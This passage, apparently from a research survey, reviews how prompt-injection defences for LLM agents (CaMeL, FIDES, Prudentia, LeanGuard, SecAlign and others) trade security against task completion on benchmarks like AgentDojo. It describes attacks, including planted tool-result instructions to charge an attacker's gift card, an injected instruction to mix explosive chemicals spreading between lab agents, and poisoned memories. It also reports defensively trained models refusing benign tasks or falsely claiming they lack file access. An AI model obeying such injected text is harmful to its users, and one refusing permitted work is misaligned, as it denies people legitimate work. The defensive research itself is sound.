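Emailing a document to a named colleague is data-independent, because the steps are the same whatever the document contains. Carrying out the to-do list is data-dependent, because booking a room and booking a taxi need different calls, and the agent has to read the list to know which to make. Under these policies, an agent can do a data-dependent task if it only has to report back to the user after reading, but it runs into problems when it has to act on untrusted text.

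Confidentiality rules have a similar effect. Garby and colleagues describe a program that emails someone if an account balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL refuses to send the email because receiving it would reveal something about the balance. It would also refuse if a customer used the same kind of program to let a landlord know that the rent was covered, unless the policy allowed the landlord to learn that.

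### What the checks cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues report that, with policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model. The basic agent was subject to the same checks, so these gains measure how much hiding data helps an agent that has to obey the policy. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, a loss due to the extra machinery alone. Neither comparison measures the full loss of utility in moving from an undefended agent to a protected one.

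Kolluri and colleagues write that deterministic policies, which fixed code enforces, reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, citing the CaMeL and FIDES papers. They don't specify whether the 30% is in percentage points or relative. In their own runs with GPT-4o, the undefended agent completed 72.2% of tasks, while the agent with FIDES completed 50.3% when nobody was available to approve a blocked call. That is a loss of 22 percentage points, or 30% in relative terms.

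Only 6 of the 22 points came from blocked calls. When Kolluri and colleagues counted every blocked call as approved, FIDES still completed only 56.3% of tasks, a loss of about 16 points. This loss most likely occurred because GPT-4o worked poorly with hidden variables and quarantined queries.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reran published defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29.97% of benign tasks, against 63.54% for the undefended agent. The gap was narrower under attack, where CaMeL completed 33.39% and the undefended agent 48.27%. The only other defence with no successful attacks was IsolateGPT, which keeps each application in its own container, and it completed 6.25% of benign tasks. The small model helps to explain CaMeL's low score, because CaMeL's planning model has to write a correct program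 before it reads any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's utility cost on AgentDojo comparatively modest and predicts that it will fall as models get better at planning and writing code.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policy checks, to separate the policy's effect from that of the rest of the system. Turning the checks on halved utility. They then tested their own agent, written in a language that attaches a label to every value and passes the labels on at every step. With enforcement always on, its utility matched that of CaMeL without checks, within the margin of error, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. So enforcement did not have to halve utility on these few tasks.

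CaMeL's protection is also incomplete, despite its utility losses. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips that branch, the variable stays public, and its unchanged value reveals the secret.

AgentSys, Wen and colleagues' own system, had the best result in their comparison, completing 64.36% of benign tasks and letting through 0.78% of attacks. Before calling a tool, its main agent lists the fields it expects back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns only those fields, so the main agent's context stays short and mostly free of outside text. This is good evidence that isolating outside text needn't reduce utility. However, AgentSys can't guarantee that attacks will fail, because a text field can still carry an attacker's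 words and a language model decides whether a worker may make further calls that change something.

A stricter version of the defense removed anything resembling an instruction from every tool result, instead of only after the checker had refused a call. This lowered attack success by 0.6 points, from 0.78% to 0.18%, but it also lowered benign utility by 13.5 points, from 64.36% to 50.85%.

### Counting approvals

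Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between protected and undefended agents is unfair to these defences. Many deployed agents ask a person before doing anything consequential. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user to approve others. Evaluations usually let the undefended agent act freely but allow the protected agent no approvals, which in effect compares an agent with unlimited human supervision to one with none.

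Their alternative is to count how many actions need approval. For each run, let v be the number of tool calls that the policy doesn't allow. The task completion rate at k, or TCR@k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with v at most k. TCR@0 is the share completed without any approvals, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary score with unlimited approvals. A second measure, the human-in-the-loop load, is the sum of v over all successful runs.

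The evaluation covered four agents on AgentDojo, with five runs each. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential call. The second adds labels and policies to the basic agent, so that it needs approval only when a call fails a check. The third is FIDES, and the fourth is Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose model is given the policies and takes them into account when planning.

| Agent | GPT-4o, unlimited approvals | GPT-4o, no approvals | GPT-5, unlimited approvals | GPT-5, no approvals | Approvals needed with GPT-5 |
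|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.2% | 28.0% | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.2% | 38.4% | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 61.4% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without any approvals, about as many as the basic agent completed with unlimited approvals. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that strict enforcement must prevent agents from completing a large share of AgentDojo tasks. Prudentia completed 80.0% with approvals, and the 7.3-point gap is the best available estimate of the loss that is hard to avoid. The estimate may be slightly too high, because Kolluri and colleagues let disallowed calls go ahead and counted them afterwards, so an agent that would have found another route after a refusal counts as needing approval. The gap would probably be larger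 on a benchmark with more data-dependent tasks, such as AgentDyn.

Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask the employee to endorse a whole message. Endorsing the to-do email changes its label to trusted, and Prudentia then carries out the ten items without interruption, whereas FIDES would need ten approvals. A single approval is more convenient but riskier, because an employee who skims the email and misses a planted eleventh item has approved that too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person would stop any malicious call, so their figure of zero successful attacks depends on the person as well as the policy. They acknowledge that people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without reading.

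Data-independent tasks produced no such trade-off. In WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, the agent must post a comment or upvote a post on a page that contains an attacker's text. Prudentia never needed an approval, and no attack on it succeeded. It also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with all four models on both websites. The injected text often confused the basic agent, but Prudentia kept that text out of its planning model's context.

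Some of the burden of protection shifts from failed tasks to higher running costs. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that Prudentia with GPT-4o cost between 3.9 and 6.3 US cents per task, depending on the setting, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels. They had not tried to reduce these costs.

Whether a company should accept the reply depends on what it would do without Prudentia. If its staff already approve every outgoing email, Prudentia saves them work. If it would let an undefended assistant send emails unsupervised, every task that waits for approval is a loss, and the usual comparison is the right one.

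### A guard that allows only reading

*LeanGuard*, by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), includes the most direct test of removing a power altogether. LeanGuard is a program that checks every tool call before it runs. Its policies are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. A policy has three kinds of rule. A permit puts an action in an allowed class, a requirement adds a condition such as the customer's confirmation, and a forbid rules an action out. The decision is

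allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no check fails with an error)

where ∧ means "and". LeanGuard takes its facts from the application's database and its own record of earlier events, and ignores what the agent or a tool result claims. In one of the examples, a note planted in a tool result tells a shop's agent to charge the price difference on an exchange to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the call, because its records show no confirmation from the customer and no such card on the account. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent looked up an order before changing it. If a fact is missing or malformed, LeanGuard denies the call.

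Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the written policy. The proof doesn't show that the policy is sensible, and they chose a very restrictive one for their attack experiment. On DTap, a platform for testing attacks on agents, the agents could read the customer's own records and public data, but they had no authority to write anything and no way to obtain that authority. The researchers tested five open-weight Qwen models in seven settings.

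| Setting | Benign success, no guard | Benign success, read-only | Direct attack success, no guard | Direct attack success, read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
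| File system | 22.2% | 3.0% | no such tasks | no such tasks |
| All | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

Telecom lost no utility because its honest tasks rarely need writes, while most of its attacks do. In travel and finance, honest customers want to book and trade, so the same policy stopped all the honest work along with every direct attack. In the calculation above, a was high in all three domains, but h was close to zero only in telecom.

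The overlap also appears in the calls that unguarded agents attempted. Outside the medical setting, the read-only policy would have stopped at least one call in 72.6% of attack runs and 76.2% of benign runs, so it did not separate attacks from benign work.

Sankar and colleagues examined the 1,918 benign cases that an agent solved without the guard but failed with it, and sorted them by the guard's first intervention.

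| First intervention | Cases |
|---|---|
| Denied the registration of a medical patient | 992 |
| Denied a write that lacked authority or approval | 810 |
| Could not work out what the call would do | 67 |
| Another missing fact or error | 36 |
| None (the runs differed by chance) | 13 |

The medical figure exaggerates the inherent loss. LeanGuard blocked patient registration, and most later calls then failed because the patient did not exist, so a single overlooked permission accounts for half of the lost cases. Without the medical setting, benign success still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%, and 810 of the 926 remaining lost cases were writes that nobody had authorised, such as a booking, a trade, a case note or an email. LeanGuard can allow such writes if the application grants the exact permission and the customer confirms. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark where Sankar and colleagues'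 policies did allow confirmed writes, LeanGuard lowered task success by only two to four points. The read-only result therefore measures the value of write access, and a developer who can grant that access case by case loses much less.

Even the read-only policy did not stop every attack. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the agent changed nothing, and in 158 of them LeanGuard allowed no tool calls. The harm was in the agent's reply, which gave, for example, a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. Neither removing tools nor labelling data prevents an agent from misinforming its user.

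### The same edit for seven agents

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested defences that rely on the model's judgement instead of fixed rules. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager and an engineer who controls a robot. After two ordinary messages, an attacker sent one of the other five agents an instruction to mix chemicals that explode. In undefended runs, the instruction often spread from agent to agent until the robot carried it out. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, and defined robustness as the share that did not end in an explosion.

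Every agent received the same defence, which makes this a test of blanket hardening. Two of the defences were safety instructions in the system prompt. The passive version warned agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to work against their spread. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of receiving a malicious request, placed at the start of an agent's history. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also warned its colleagues. The remembered requests had nothing to do with explosives; one asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a certain address.

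To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues took 30 agents from undisturbed simulations, added a defence, and gave them harmless but unusual instructions. The score is the share of instructions the agents followed, averaged over five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defence on every agent | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
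| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions raised robustness by about 11 points but made agents refuse many harmless requests. In one version of GPT-4o, active instructions cut cooperation from 91.7% to 16.7%. The active vaccine protected at least as well with no measurable loss of cooperation. All the edits were made to the same agents, so the difference must come from the form of the edits. A plausible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a general warning sets no limit on suspicion, while an example shows one clearly malicious request and a suitable response.

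The defence with the highest average robustness did not visibly reduce utility, which counts against the claim that strong protection always does. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Peigné and colleagues used following an odd instruction as a stand-in for useful teamwork, and did not check whether the laboratory still finished its research. They used 12 attack prompts with a single goal, and describe both their attacks and their defences as simple. Even with the active vaccine, an average of one run in ten ended in an explosion, whereas CaMeL and FIDES aim to rule attacks out. The effect also varied between models. The passive vaccine did not improve GPT-4o-mini's robustness, and the safety instructions reduced GPT-3.5's.

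### Defences for an agent's memory

If an agent remembers earlier conversations, an attacker can also plant a false memory that the agent retrieves weeks later. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how much four defences against this attack reduce utility when nobody is attacking. The first blocks messages that match known injection phrases, and the second blocks messages that didn't come from the user. The third has a language model screen each message before the agent stores anything from it. The fourth, a reranker, has a language model assess each memory when the agent retrieves it, and drops any judged untrustworthy.

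Bhowmik ran each defence three times on five long conversations with 255 questions, using the same agent model throughout. None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy. The reranker changed it by +0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.8. The increase in token use ranged from zero to 4.5%, the latter with all four defences together.

An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered utility by 4.4 points, but the agent with the reranker answered on a different model from the undefended agent. When Bhowmik ran the undefended agent on that other model, the switch alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points, and the remaining 1.5 could have been chance. Other studies that compare a defended agent with a baseline on a different model may contain the same error.

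Much of what the reranker did also did not show up in accuracy. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. The withheld memory was relevant to the question in 26 of those 48 cases, but the agent got wrong an answer that the undefended agent had got right in only three. Removals probably changed so few answers because the agent had retrieved up to nine other memories. An agent that needs one particular record, such as the employee's leave balance, could not fall back on other memories in this way.

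The study does not show whether effective protection reduces utility, because Bhowmik ran no attacks. The phrase filter never triggered. Neither did the source check, because the conversations contain no information about where a message came from. The screening model blocked 9 of 2,250 messages. Filters that act this rarely will barely reduce utility, whether or not they would stop an attacker.

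## The view that the cost depends on what happens after a block

Bhowmik's reranker often withheld relevant memories, but the agent usually had others to fall back on and still answered correctly. On the third view, the utility lost to hardening depends mostly on such fallbacks, because a block makes a task fail only when the agent cannot find another way to complete it. Suppose a defence blocks a step in a share b of the tasks that the agent would otherwise complete, and the agent still finishes a share r of those blocked tasks. The loss is then b × (1 − r). This view is about raising r rather than lowering b through better targeting.

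Suppose the staff assistant's retrieval agent requests the bonus record before anyone has verified the employee's identity, and a policy program blocks the call. If the agent then verifies her identity and asks again, it loses a few seconds, but if it repeats the same call until it runs out of steps, the same block leads to the whole task failing.

### Refusal-and-retry loops

Li and Zhao (2026, *The Autonomy Tax*) studied such loops in models trained to resist prompt injection. They ran the 97 AgentDojo user tasks with a limit of ten steps each. No attacker was pursuing a goal, but they added an attack-like phrase to about 30% of the tool results. When a model refused or wrote an action that the software could not read, the software reported the failure and asked for an alternative. Each retry used up a step.

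The tests covered three kinds of defensive training. StruQ puts instructions and data inside different tags and trains the model to obey only the instructions. SecAlign shows the model pairs of responses to poisoned text and trains it to prefer the safe one. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign.

| Model | Training | First step failed | Completed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.1% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
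| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

With StruQ and SecAlign, between 46% and 77% of tasks failed at the first step, compared with 2% to 3% for the untrained models. By then the model had read only its instructions and the task, so no tool result could have caused the failure. The StruQ models mostly wrote malformed actions, while the SecAlign models refused. One SecAlign model, asked to find a quarterly report, replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the file tools. In another task, Mistral with SecAlign looked up a bank balance correctly and then answered nine times in a row that it could not proceed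 with financial transactions.

The two StruQ rows are the most useful for this view because both models failed the first step about equally often. Llama failed it on 75 tasks but completed 78 in all. Its first step was valid on only 22 tasks, so it must have recovered on at least 56 of the 75. Mistral failed the first step on 74 tasks and completed only 14 in all, so it recovered on at most 14.

However, the completion rates may include tasks that the agent got wrong. Li and Zhao write that a task is complete when the agent ends it with the correct result, so tasks that ended with a wrong answer should be counted separately. But the completion and time-out rates add up to 100% in every row, which leaves no wrong answers in 679 runs. This is hard to believe of models this small. Llama's 86.6% is also well above the 69% that Debenedetti and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. The scoring probably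 treated a task as complete whenever the agent declared itself finished.

A breakdown by number of steps also supports this. Llama with StruQ finished 40 tasks within two steps, but had a valid first step in only 22. It must therefore have ended at least 18 tasks without a successful tool call, and hardly any AgentDojo task can be solved that way. Some of Llama's apparent recoveries were probably tasks it ended early. Time-outs are more reliable evidence, since an agent that never finishes has certainly failed. Mistral with SecAlign timed out on 96 of 97 tasks, but Mistral without SecAlign had already timed out on 48.

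The training data may also have inflated the number of refusals. In Li and Zhao's sample training item, the user asks for a file's contents, and the preferred response declines and warns of adversarial instructions. Dhouib and colleagues, however, describe this kind of training as favouring responses that continue the legitimate task. A model rewarded for declining will probably decline more often than one rewarded for finishing the task.

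Meta SecAlign is the counter-example in the same table. It completed 85.6% of tasks, 1.0 point (one task) below untrained Llama-3. The comparison is imperfect because Meta trained it from Llama-3.1, for which Li and Zhao give no untrained AgentDojo result. Still, it rarely failed the first step, so defensive training does not have to produce these loops.

All of these models are small and old, but Dhouib and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in newer ones. After training with SecAlign++, the method behind Meta SecAlign, Gemma-4-12B lost seven points of benign task success on AgentDojo. It lost 16 points (from 61.7% to 45.6%) on AgentDyn, where tool results more often contain directions that the agent needs. Nemotron lost nothing on AgentDojo and about three points on AgentDyn. Their own method trains on tasks in which a tool result may show the agent how to proceed after a failed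 action, and with it Gemma scored 60.0% on AgentDyn. That fits the view that training can preserve an agent's ability to recover, although the method also keeps the model closer to its original behaviour in general.

### Telling the agent which rule it broke

Sankar and colleagues tested whether explaining a denial helps the agent. They used the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, where their guard, LeanGuard, allows writes that the customer has confirmed. In one version of the test, the denial message stated only that the call had not run. In the other, it also included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks once per version, for 1,390 runs per version, with another language model playing the customer.

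| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | none | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out | none | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

Agents wasted fewer calls when a denial came with a reason. They repeated the denied call on their next attempt, and were denied again, 22% of the time when given a reason and 30% of the time when not. The smallest model did not improve on this measure.

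A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the two versions were equally good. The fall in task success with bare denials has a p-value of 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large. The 1.8-point loss that remains when denials include reasons has a p-value of 0.21, but this does not show that the loss is zero. If the runs are treated as independent, the data are compatible with a loss of up to about five points. The rise in recovered actions from 5.5% to 9.1% has a p-value of 0.02, but the gain in task success from bare denials to denials with reasons has a p-value of only 0.13. Sankar and colleagues have fair evidence that reasons help agents recover, and weak evidence that they help agents finish more tasks.

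Recoveries can explain only part of the gain in task success. Success rose by two points, or about 28 tasks, but the number of solved tasks that included a recovery rose by only 10, from 25 to 35. Fewer wasted calls and chance may each account for some of the rest.

Chance strongly affects the results because the simulated customer behaves differently from run to run. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with reasons than with bare denials (71.2% against 75.9%, p = 0.16). It solved 43 tasks only in the bare-denial version, but in 35 of these the agent never received a denial in the version with reasons, so the reasons cannot have caused the failure. The gains of 2.2 to 5.8 points for the other four models could contain just as much noise.

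The recovery rate also understates how often agents recover, because it counts only denied actions that the agent later carried out. It excludes cases where the agent solved the task with a different tool. Sankar and colleagues sorted all 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them.

| Fix needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own list | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as verifying the customer | 298 |
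| Different argument values | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| None, because the action was already done | 191 |
| None, because the rules forbid the action | 153 |

About four fifths of the denials had a fix. Most of the 534 denials in the first row came from telecom agents that tried to operate the customer's phone when they should have asked the customer to do it.

### Repairs that a computer can prove

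For the 252 denials caused by argument values, Sankar and colleagues also tested a fix that doesn't rely on the model. A search program tries up to 32 small edits to the denied call, in order of preference, and returns the first edited call that Lean can prove the policy allows. Developers define which edits keep the user's intention. For example, if a customer has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the program can suggest 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

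The program found a proved repair for 88 of the 252 denials (34.9%), typically in two milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The proof guarantees that the policy permits the edited call but not that the customer wants it. A customer who hoped to use up a certificate may not want to pay by card. LeanGuard would also require a new confirmation, because each confirmation covers only the exact call the customer saw.

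The search ran on recorded denials after the experiment, so no agent received a repair. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and it solved the task in 16 of them. In the other 66 cases it solved 7. This does not show that delivering the repairs would have raised task success, because an agent that works out the correction unaided is probably better at the rest of the task. Any benefit would go mainly to weak models, since the two smallest made 179 of the 252 argument errors. Qwen3.8-27B made six, none of which the program could repair.

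### Stopping the run or letting it continue

Many guards respond to a suspicious call by ending the run, which makes r zero. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared this with returning the guard's analysis to the agent and letting it continue, using a model called TS-Guard to judge the agent's behaviour in both set-ups. On AgentDojo under attack, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 26.87% of the users' tasks and carried out 56.16% of the attacks. When the guard ended suspicious runs, the agent completed 20.79% of the tasks and carried out 0.95% of the attacks. When the guard returned its analysis, the agent completed 42.78% and carried out 1.16%. The set-up that ended runs also used a second detector on incoming text, so some of the difference may come from extra false alarms.

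The quality of the feedback also mattered. When Mou and colleagues replaced TS-Guard with either of two less accurate guard models, the GPT-4o agent completed fewer tasks than with no defence, even though it could continue after a block. On another benchmark, an agent using a smaller Qwen model had 58.12% utility when it received a full analysis as feedback. When it received only a safety rating, its utility was 52.45%, about the same as with no defence. Attack success was 7.00% with the analysis and 26.04% with the rating.

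Studies of ordinary tool faults also find that useful feedback helps some agents. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that detects when a tool has silently failed and adds a notice to the tool's result. Four models together completed 35 of 320 workflows without the notices and 90 with them. In 48.6% of cases the agent switched to a substitute tool listed in the notice, and in 14.0% it retried.

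*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder, using agents that edited files and issues in a private GitLab installation. The advice changed success by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 points in the three main comparisons, but missing results leave the last two inconclusive. Revised advice produced 161 successes in 192 planned runs, against 142 with neutral feedback. It helped GPT-4o mini, while the stronger models Sol and Claude already completed every recoverable task.

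Even a strong model can lose much of its utility to a defense. *AutoDojo* reports that the PIGuard detector cut the benign success of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a frontier model, from 89.5% to 54.4%. The detector could add little protection against the fixed attacks, which succeeded less than 10% of the time without it. A capable agent can correct a bad tool call, but it cannot easily do without information that a filter keeps flagging.

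An agent that knows the rules in advance can avoid some blocks. In Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues put each tool's policy in the tool's description. Before the agent opens a variable that holds untrusted text, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it will make afterwards. Their experiments also produced loops like those Li and Zhao found. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that failed the policy checks and made no progress.

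### Revising the plan and the policy

Feedback is useful only if the agent may change course. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that agents for open-ended work must be able to revise both their plan (the steps they intend to take) and their security policy (what they are allowed to do) during a task. CaMeL fixes its plan before reading any outside data, which protects the plan but prevents the agent from revising it when something unexpected happens.

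In one of their examples, a user asks for a chart of last week's sales, and the billing service reports that the address no longer exists. A useful agent would read the new documentation and switch to the new address, while an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. In another, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The evidence is in a log file that the initial policy does not cover. The agent must read the log to learn which source files to open next, so nobody could have listed them at the start. Writing branches into the plan helps with a few foreseeable errors, but an attacker who controls a tool result may then be able to choose the branch.

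By this argument, the utility lost to a fixed plan may not show up in tests. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy. An agent that could never revise either would therefore lose at most about six percentage points on AgentDojo, but it could lose far more on debugging tasks.

Revision also creates a risk, which Xiang and colleagues call a security paradox. If a tool result can change the plan, an attacker who writes the tool result can try to change it too. They criticise Progent because it feeds unrestricted tool results to the language model that updates its permission rules, so an attacker can target that model directly. They propose that a model judge each revision using only a structured description of the change, such as "replace the old billing address with the new one", without seeing the raw text. The model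 would decide whether the user's task justifies the change, and a person would decide unclear cases.

This limits the attack but doesn't eliminate it. The new address may come from a page that the attacker wrote, and a short, tidy description of a malicious change can look as reasonable as a description of an honest one. Xiang and colleagues accept that they can't give a formal guarantee with a model-based judge, and aim instead to make attacks take more effort.

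Current experiments provide little evidence about the size of this risk. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a judging model found policy violations in 6.5% of runs where denials came with reasons and 5.6% of runs with bare denials (p = 0.30). In Mou and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate rose by only 0.2 points when agents could continue. In both studies, the agent learned why a call had failed, but the rules stayed the same. Neither study tested the more dangerous case, in which a tool result can loosen the rules.

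### When no permission exists

Feedback does not help an agent complete a task when the agent has no way to get the permission it needs. In Sankar and colleagues' read-only experiment, every denial came with a reason, but the agents still lost most of their benign work because they could not obtain write access. In the formula, r is close to zero for such tasks, so the loss depends almost entirely on how many of them there are.

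Some of these denials are correct. If an employee asks the staff assistant for a colleague's bonus record, the assistant should refuse however she words the request, and the refusal should not count as a cost of hardening. But if the developer forgot to give the payroll clerk access to bonus records, her request fails in the same way, and only someone who can change the policy can fix the mistake. The best the assistant can do is stop retrying and tell her whom to ask.

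## How an early restriction spreads through a sequence

When a single agent is blocked, it sees which call failed and can try another. In a sequential pipeline, a restriction on one agent can make a different agent fail several stages later, with no record of what went missing. Shukla and colleagues say their HR assistant did so badly without the analyzer because an over-restrictive edit at an early stage affected every later stage. Their two examples of excessive hardening are a filter that removes a field the next agent needs and a validator that rejects a harmless argument. An agent can also refuse its part of the work and pass on nothing.

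### One request without its employee number

Suppose an employee writes, "How many days of leave do I have left? My number is 4417." The developer has added a filter that replaces personal identifiers with the word "redacted" at every handoff.

| Stage | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The full message | Notes the request and the number; the filter then removes the number |
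| Validation | "Leave balance, employee redacted" | Confirms that staff may ask for leave balances |
| Retrieval | The same text, marked valid | Searches the database for employee "redacted" and finds nothing |
| Routing | "No record found" | Sees no dates that need approval and passes the message on |
| Reply | "No record found" | Tells the employee that she has no leave balance on file |

Each agent handled its input reasonably, but the employee still got a false answer. The error was easiest to catch at validation, one step after the gathering agent had read the number. At the reply stage, the system could only have asked her to resend the number, and the filter would have removed it again.

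Ordinary errors spread in much the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between where an error entered and where it became visible. Of these runs, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. The study covered errors such as fabricated facts and misread observations, so it doesn't measure how often hardening causes errors.

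One result from Shukla and colleagues suggests that their HR assistant also gave false answers. After hardening, 23.1% of its outputs were unsupported, and it failed the same share of benign requests. We would expect this match if the last agent answers even when the record is missing. The match may also be a coincidence, because the two shares differ for the hiring application and the trip planner.

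### A missing field

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) measured how often models complete tasks after a filter removes identifiers that the tasks depend on. The filter was meant to keep file paths, email addresses and passwords from the company that hosts the model. On 200 short workflow tasks, four models succeeded 93.5% to 100% of the time with the original text. After generic redaction, all four succeeded 2.5% of the time, probably because even a stronger model can't recover a value that isn't in the text. The tasks were synthetic and depended heavily on paths and identifiers, so 2.5% is close to a worst case.

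Placeholders that state the type of the missing value raised success to between 20.5% and 38.5%. SlotGuard reached 89.5% to 100%. It gives the model a stable stand-in that keeps the useful structure, such as the folder and file type, and restores the real value locally just before a tool runs. In the staff assistant, the filter could replace 4417 with "EMPLOYEE_1", and the database tool could convert it back. This would hide the number, but an agent that obeys a planted instruction could still use the stand-in to fetch the bonus, so the tool would also need a rule that limits it to the requester's own record.

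Omitting a field's name can do as much damage as omitting its value. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had models build business agents, with a coordinating model delegating the coding to a second model that saw only the coordinator's written instructions. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinator knew the name of the field that holds attached documents but left it out of the instructions. One of the resulting programs looked for the document under three other names and never found the contract it was meant to review. On the contract-review task, builds with this fault scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Some of that gap comes from differences between the models, since the two strongest never omitted the name, while the weaker ones omitted it more often and probably wrote worse programs too.

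Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, isolated the effect of the missing information. They ran chains of model calls on mathematics problems, showing each stage either only the previous stage's output or the original problem as well. Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems in the first case and 55.5% in the second. All 21 models were small and the problems did not involve security, but the experiment also shows where to restore missing information. In a chain with one handoff that lost information, showing the problem to the stage just after the loss raised Gemma's score by 23.5 points, almost as much as showing it to every stage. Showing it to the stage before the loss lowered the score by 2.5 points. By analogy, the employee number has to reach the retrieval agent, and giving the gathering agent more context would not help.

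The wording of the filter also matters. In one chain, a stage had to list the quantities in the problem. When Bu and colleagues told it to keep the relationships between those quantities too, Gemma's loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. A filter written for the next agent's task can keep the information that agent needs.

### A refusal that arrives as silence

Suppose instead that the number survives, but the retrieval agent's prompt forbids disclosing personal data, so the agent refuses to look up the balance. If it hands over the refusal and the reason, the reply agent can pass both on to the employee, but if it hands over an empty field, the next agent can't tell a refusal from a search that found nothing.

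Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found this confusion in an agent that diagnoses computer faults by dividing the work among several workers. Handing over results was optional, and 98 of 554 workers handed over nothing. The stage that wrote the verdict could treat a missing handoff as "nothing found". The paper does not describe these workers as refusing, but a missing handoff looks the same whatever caused it. Sehgal and colleagues fixed the problem by making the handoff automatic.

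An explicit refusal does not always stop the next agent either. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that could return a refusal when the available documents did not contain the answer. With this tool, three agents declined to answer 83.7% of these unanswerable questions on average, up from 24.4%. Two stronger agents, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, increased only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A reply agent that behaves like these two might state a leave balance that no database returned.

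As with a single agent, recovery depends largely on whether the information is available elsewhere. Sehgal and colleagues deliberately cut off the ends of long tool results. When the culprit also appeared in other results, the agent still named it in all 15 runs, but used up to 43% more tool calls. On a recording where the culprit was hard to find any other way, the agent named it in none of the five runs with the cut and in three of the six without it. The staff assistant's retrieval agent has only the handoff to work from, so it resembles the second case.

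### A validator that rejects a legitimate argument

Suppose the developer restricts the database tool to four-digit employee numbers. A colleague who joined through a merger has the number M-208. Every agent handles her request correctly, but the tool rejects it.

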